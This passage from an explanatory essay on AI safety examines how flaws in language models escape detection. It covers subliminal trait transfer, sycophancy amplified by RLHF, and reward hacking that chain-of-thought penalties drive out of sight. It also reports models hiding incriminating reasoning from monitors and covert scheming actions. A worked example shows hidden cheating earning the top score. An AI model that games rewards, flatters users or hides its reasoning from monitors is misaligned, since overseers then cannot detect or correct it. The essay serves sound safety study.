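A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point would help. Let Δ be the small change in the base model's weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about *J*Δ. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards those outputs changes its weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is proportional to:

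Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at a right angle to it. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different base, because its *J* is different.

The effect can be large. In the replication by van der Weijden's group, a Qwen student that learned from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against about 0.06% for the control student. A classifier could hardly distinguish a biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite, and one model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that numbers could transmit more complicated behaviour too. After learning from a teacher that cheated, their students tried to hack a chess program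 in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%, though these students were also given the probabilities the teacher had assigned to alternative numbers.

Later work shows that a shared base makes a great difference but isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave a Qwen student and a Llama student the same million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number lists. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training text in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain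 of 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's word probabilities instead, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) regard the effect as fragile. In their experiments, it appeared when they trained a small adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the student's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) differed from the one used in training. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all the weights of one small model, so it doesn't depend entirely on adapters.

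The sensitivity to the system prompt may be bad news for reviewers, however. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a love of owls through ten generations, each a fresh copy of the same base trained on its predecessor's numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet a probe still detected the trait on every test question. Someone who had tested only the answers, and only without that prompt, would have declared these models clean. (The researchers chose two of the three family lines because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so other lines might lose the trait sooner.)

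Nobody has shown a self-concealing flaw spreading in this way, and a preference for owls doesn't prevent a model from detecting that preference. But these results are a reason not to rely on filtering the data. If the flawed translator writes training data for a successor built on the same base model, deleting every double negative may not keep the flaw out.

### Who should review the translation?

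Suppose the translator has turned "subletting is not prohibited" into a ban, and the developers want the lease checked. The easiest option is to ask the translator itself, in the same conversation. But it would be using the same weights that misread the clause, with the faulty translation already in its context. If it behaves like the models in Tsui's experiments, it may also fail to correct an error it could recognise, because the error is in its own reply.

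A copy in a new conversation can review the translation as someone else's work. That may help it catch a skipped line or a wrong date, but it reads the clause as a ban, as the original did, and so approves the translation.

An earlier checkpoint shares most of the current model's training. If training on the legal documents caused the flaw, a checkpoint from before that training will read the clause correctly and flag the ban, but if the flaw dates from the model's first training, the checkpoint will approve the ban like any other copy. An earlier checkpoint may also be less accurate on law than the current model and flag correct translations, so somebody has to check what it flags.

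Another developer's model has different weights, and it is probably the best automated reviewer for a flaw that came from one company's legal training. It is less useful if the flaw came from text that both companies used, or if one company trained its model on the other's answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a specialised AI judge whose maker warned that it might take negation too literally. Ordinary language models told to pay attention to negation still repeated nearly all of the judge's confident errors. The cause could be literal reading, shared training or disagreement among the human raters, and the data can't distinguish between them.

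A bilingual lawyer shares no weights with any of them, and she knows that a ban on subletting makes no sense if the next clause sets out the duties of subtenants. But people misread double negatives too, and the model may have learned to do so from their writing. Her independence also depends on how she works. If she reads only the translation, she sees a clear, ordinary ban. If she asks a chatbot what the original means, it may repeat the translator's mistake.

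She can't read every contract, so the developers could have the other company's model check them all and send her the disagreements. They should also send her some translations that both models accept, because the models would agree on a mistake they both make. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges have in common. Here, the trusted examples would be clauses that lawyers had translated themselves. The lawyers could include double negatives on purpose only if somebody already suspected that double negatives were a problem. If they picked clauses at random and one in 200 contained a double negative, a set of 300 would have a 78% chance of including at least one.

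## Can training favour flaws that stay hidden?

Some strokes leave the patient unaware of her paralysis, but her unawareness played no part in causing the stroke. Training, by contrast, can favour flaws that go unnoticed, because it strengthens whatever scores well, and a flaw doesn't lower a model's score if the people or programs scoring its answers miss it. Developers who test a model, repair what they find and test again may therefore be left mostly with flaws that their tests miss.

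### What is left after testing

In an invented example, a model has 1,000 flaws, 900 visible and 100 hidden. Each round of testing finds and removes 90% of the visible flaws but only 10% of the hidden ones. After one round, 90 of each remain, so the hidden share has risen from 10% to 50%.

| | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Total | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
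| After one round | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 9 | 81 | 90 | 90% |

Every round multiplies the ratio of hidden to visible flaws by the same factor:

factor = (1 − share of hidden flaws removed) ÷ (1 − share of visible flaws removed) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

Testing has made the model much better by removing 910 flaws, 19 of them hidden. The first round finds 820 flaws, the second 90, and a third would find about 16. About 74 flaws would then remain, all but one of them hidden, but the developers can easily conclude from the falling counts that the model is nearly clean. Gillen describes the same pattern in warning that testing and patching will use up the visible problems.

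"Hidden" here means hidden from the test, which is not quite the same as self-concealing. Asking the contract translator to list its own weaknesses would never reveal its misreading of double negatives, but comparing its work with lawyers' translations could.

### Hidden errors can become more common

In that example, testing only filters the flaws that the model already has. Training also changes how the model behaves, so it can make a hidden error more frequent. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain an obvious error and 10% contain an error that graders miss. The graders give full marks to everything except the obvious errors. If training eliminates those and the other two kinds of answer grow in proportion, right answers rise to 87.5% and hidden errors to 12.5%, so the model makes fewer errors overall but more that graders miss.

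Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970. They apply it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For any trait of the answers, one step of training produces this change in the average:

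change in trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω* × Δ*s*)

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Δ*s* is any change in the answer's own trait score. For a trait anyone can identify from the text, Δ*s* is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Only the covariance remains, and it is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more probable. In the example above, *ω* is 1.25 for right answers and hidden errors and 0 for obvious errors. The covariance for hidden errors is 0.025, which equals their rise from 10% to 12.5%.

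Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly, if the trait occurs more often in answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

To test the idea, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was right. In different training runs, the suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers then gave the models new questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time adopted almost every wrong one. The others, including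 a control trained without suggestions, were hardly affected. Presumably the small model scored better by copying than by calculating, and a correct answer earned the same reward either way.

The Price equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes, on a scale where 1 means the model always switched to the wrong suggestion. The equation is true by definition, so the close match mainly shows that the researchers estimated its terms well. They present it as a way to account for changes that have already happened, not to forecast them. The more telling result is that an error-free reward for correct answers produced a model that follows bad advice.

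One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. That requires a way to measure the trait, so it can't help with a flaw nobody has thought of measuring. No one knows how strongly real training favours hidden flaws. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes the present debate as mostly qualitative. It offers another method for finding out which training pressures make a trait more common.

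### Agreeing with the rater

The best-understood case is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models acquire it partly through preference training. The reward model that scores a chatbot's answers learns from raters, who choose between pairs of answers. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn that preference too.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. In an idealised version of this training, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), rescaled so that the total is 100%. The reward is *r*, and *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Take a question where the user believes something false. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that agree with her, and suppose that agreeing always earns *g* more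 reward than correcting her. The share that agree after training is:

new share = *p* × *e*^(*βg*) ÷ (*p* × *e*^(*βg*) + 1 − *p*)

If 20% of answers agree with the user at the start and *g* is 1, the share rises to 40% when *β* is 1, 65% when it is 2 and 83% when it is 3. Real rewards vary more than this. Answers that correct the user may score better on average while a few agreeing answers score extremely well. Hard training can then increase sycophancy even though gentle training would reduce it.

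In the formula, if *p* starts at zero it stays there, so this process amplifies a tendency the model already has but can't create one. The effect almost disappears when the model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between agreeing with the user and correcting them were common, and that the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

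A rater who holds a false belief won't see anything wrong with an answer that repeats it. Because she doesn't penalise the error, the model can learn it without having any means of concealing it. But other people may notice errors that raters miss. Three days after releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, for example, OpenAI began withdrawing it.

### Penalising what a model writes while it reasons

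Reasoning models write out their steps in a chain of thought (CoT), which a person or another model can check for signs of trouble. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for visible signs of cheating in its CoT, such as a statement that it will fake a result, could remove those signs without stopping the cheating.

Suppose a program that appears to work earns 1 point, and the grader deducts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions cheating. A model that works honestly succeeds 40% of the time, so it averages 0.4. Cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. The penalty lowers the score for open cheating, but cheating that leaves no evidence in the reasoning now scores highest.

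This is worse than filtering, because it turns visible flaws into hidden ones. In the table, the first round removed 810 visible flaws. If a tenth of those repairs had only hidden the flaw, the number of hidden flaws would have risen from 100 to 171 instead of falling to 90. The developers would have seen the same drop in visible flaws either way.

OpenAI now advises against letting training favour hidden flaws. Its September 2026 guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run.

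The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

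OpenAI's findings on monitorability became less reassuring within a year. In December 2025, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce it meaningfully. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reached the conclusion stated in its title. That September, the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring.

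The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A count of flags depends on two things, though:

flags = instances of misbehaviour × share that the monitor notices

Half as many flags could mean that the model misbehaved half as much, that the monitor noticed half as much of its misbehaviour, or some of each. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment and the model had instructions to hide in most of the tests where monitoring failed. But the number of flags alone can't show which explanation is right, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

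Selection also may not explain the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation without writing anything down. The experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, but they didn't claim that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

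Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning removes one pressure on it but doesn't guarantee that it stays readable. Soubki's experiment changed a trait that no grader had scored. Reasoning could become less readable in the same way if the highest-scoring answers tend to come with reasoning that is harder to follow. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release, which could catch such a decline whatever its cause.

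### Training a model to own up

Developers can reward candour, as OpenAI did in its 2025 work on "confessions". In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. They later questioned the models about sabotage tasks in which each had a hidden objective. The trained models were more likely to confess the details, even when the prompt pressured them to conceal the objective. Training them to admit ordinary factual errors had also made them more candid about more serious matters.

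Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to reward informative reasoning without using a monitor. They measure how much the reasoning reveals about the model's answer:

information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

If a translation is equally likely to be a permission or a ban, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. The model's reasoning removes all of it by making the outcome certain, or none of it if the reasoning fits both outcomes equally well. The researchers tried rewarding models for reducing this uncertainty. They tested three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This suggests that the harm done by penalising a model's reasoning may be at least partly reversible.

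Neither method is likely to help with a flaw that the model can't detect. Suppose the translator misreads a clause in the lease, writes, "This clause forbids subletting, so I will write a ban," and then writes the ban. Its reasoning predicts its translation perfectly, so it earns the highest possible score on Bakker and Anwar's measure. Li's method teaches a model to admit errors, but it needs examples of errors that researchers already know about. A model trained this way could admit every mistake it detects and still report none in the lease.

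The reward could even make matters worse if the grader also misreads double negatives, because it will score "I found no errors" as an honest report and training will reinforce that answer. A grader with the correct translation could penalise the report, but then the developers have already found the flaw and can work on the misreading directly.

Training for candour is more likely to work when the model has the information but doesn't report it, as with many of the errors that Tsui planted in models' own replies. Even then, the reward has to penalise false confessions, like those that Shenoy's adapter produced.

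### Does anything similar happen to patients?

Selection for hidden flaws has a partial counterpart in neurology. If a clinic treats only people who complain of symptoms, unaware patients become a larger share of those left untreated, just as hidden flaws become a larger share of those that survive testing. But the clinic only changes who remains untreated and doesn't make anyone's stroke harder to notice.

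Rehabilitation may be a counterpart to penalising an AI system's reasoning. Besharati and colleagues mention the possibility that a patient has only learned the expected answer from repeated questions. She then says that her arm is paralysed, and the doctor loses a useful sign that she still doesn't believe it. The questions changed her answers but did not affect where the stroke occurred.

On the motivational account of anosognosia, unawareness protects the patient from distress. That motive can only act on damage that has already happened, so even if a stroke in the right hemisphere is easier to deny than one in the left, that does not make it more likely to occur.

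The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own falsehoods show fewer signs of lying, and so deceive others better. If he was right, selection favoured people who concealed certain facts even from themselves. This might help explain why people can deny something so obvious, and why a damaged brain might fall back on a flattering picture of itself. But the lesion itself still wouldn't be a product of selection. Evolution also had little opportunity to shape how people respond to strokes, because most strokes happen after people have finished having children.

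The claim that there is no counterpart is therefore right about the lesion but too strong about how the mind copes with it. Trivers's reasoning may apply better to AI training than to strokes. Suppose developers penalised a model whenever a probe detected signs of lying in its activations. A model that sincerely misjudged its own behaviour would pass more easily than one that knew the truth and hid it, so training could turn a deceptive model into an unaware one. This is conjecture, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

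### Unawareness and scheming

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such an AI to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. A trader who does this well looks lawful and unusually successful to someone who sees only the results.

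The trader is very different from a patient with anosognosia. He knows what he has done and can behave differently when an inspector is watching, whereas she denies her paralysis to a doctor who can see her arm lying on the bed. Strategic concealment also depends on the kind of self-monitoring she has lost, because the trader has to know what to hide. We can therefore learn very little about how a scheming model would behave by studying patients like her.

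The two problems also call for different remedies. Better self-monitoring would help an unaware model find its mistranslation, but it might help a scheming model hide one. Changing the incentives could lead a scheming model to disclose the error, but an unaware model can't disclose an error it hasn't detected. This difference wouldn't reliably tell the two apart, though, since Besharati's patients became more aware of their paralysis after criticism on an unrelated task. Training can still favour both problems, because a grader who misses the error gives the same score to a sincere report as to a dishonest one.

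Measurements of scheming exclude, by design, models that don't know they are misreporting. OpenAI and Apollo Research counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They then taught two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests. A model that sincerely misreports its work takes no covert action under this definition, so it could have scored 0% before the training.

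Apollo Research wants developers to be able to show that training gave their models no incentive to subvert human control, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about doing so. Such evidence would be reassuring about scheming, but a model translating a contract can misread a double negative without any subversive reasoning for monitors to detect. To rule out that training favoured this flaw, developers would have to show that whoever graded the translations could read double negatives correctly.
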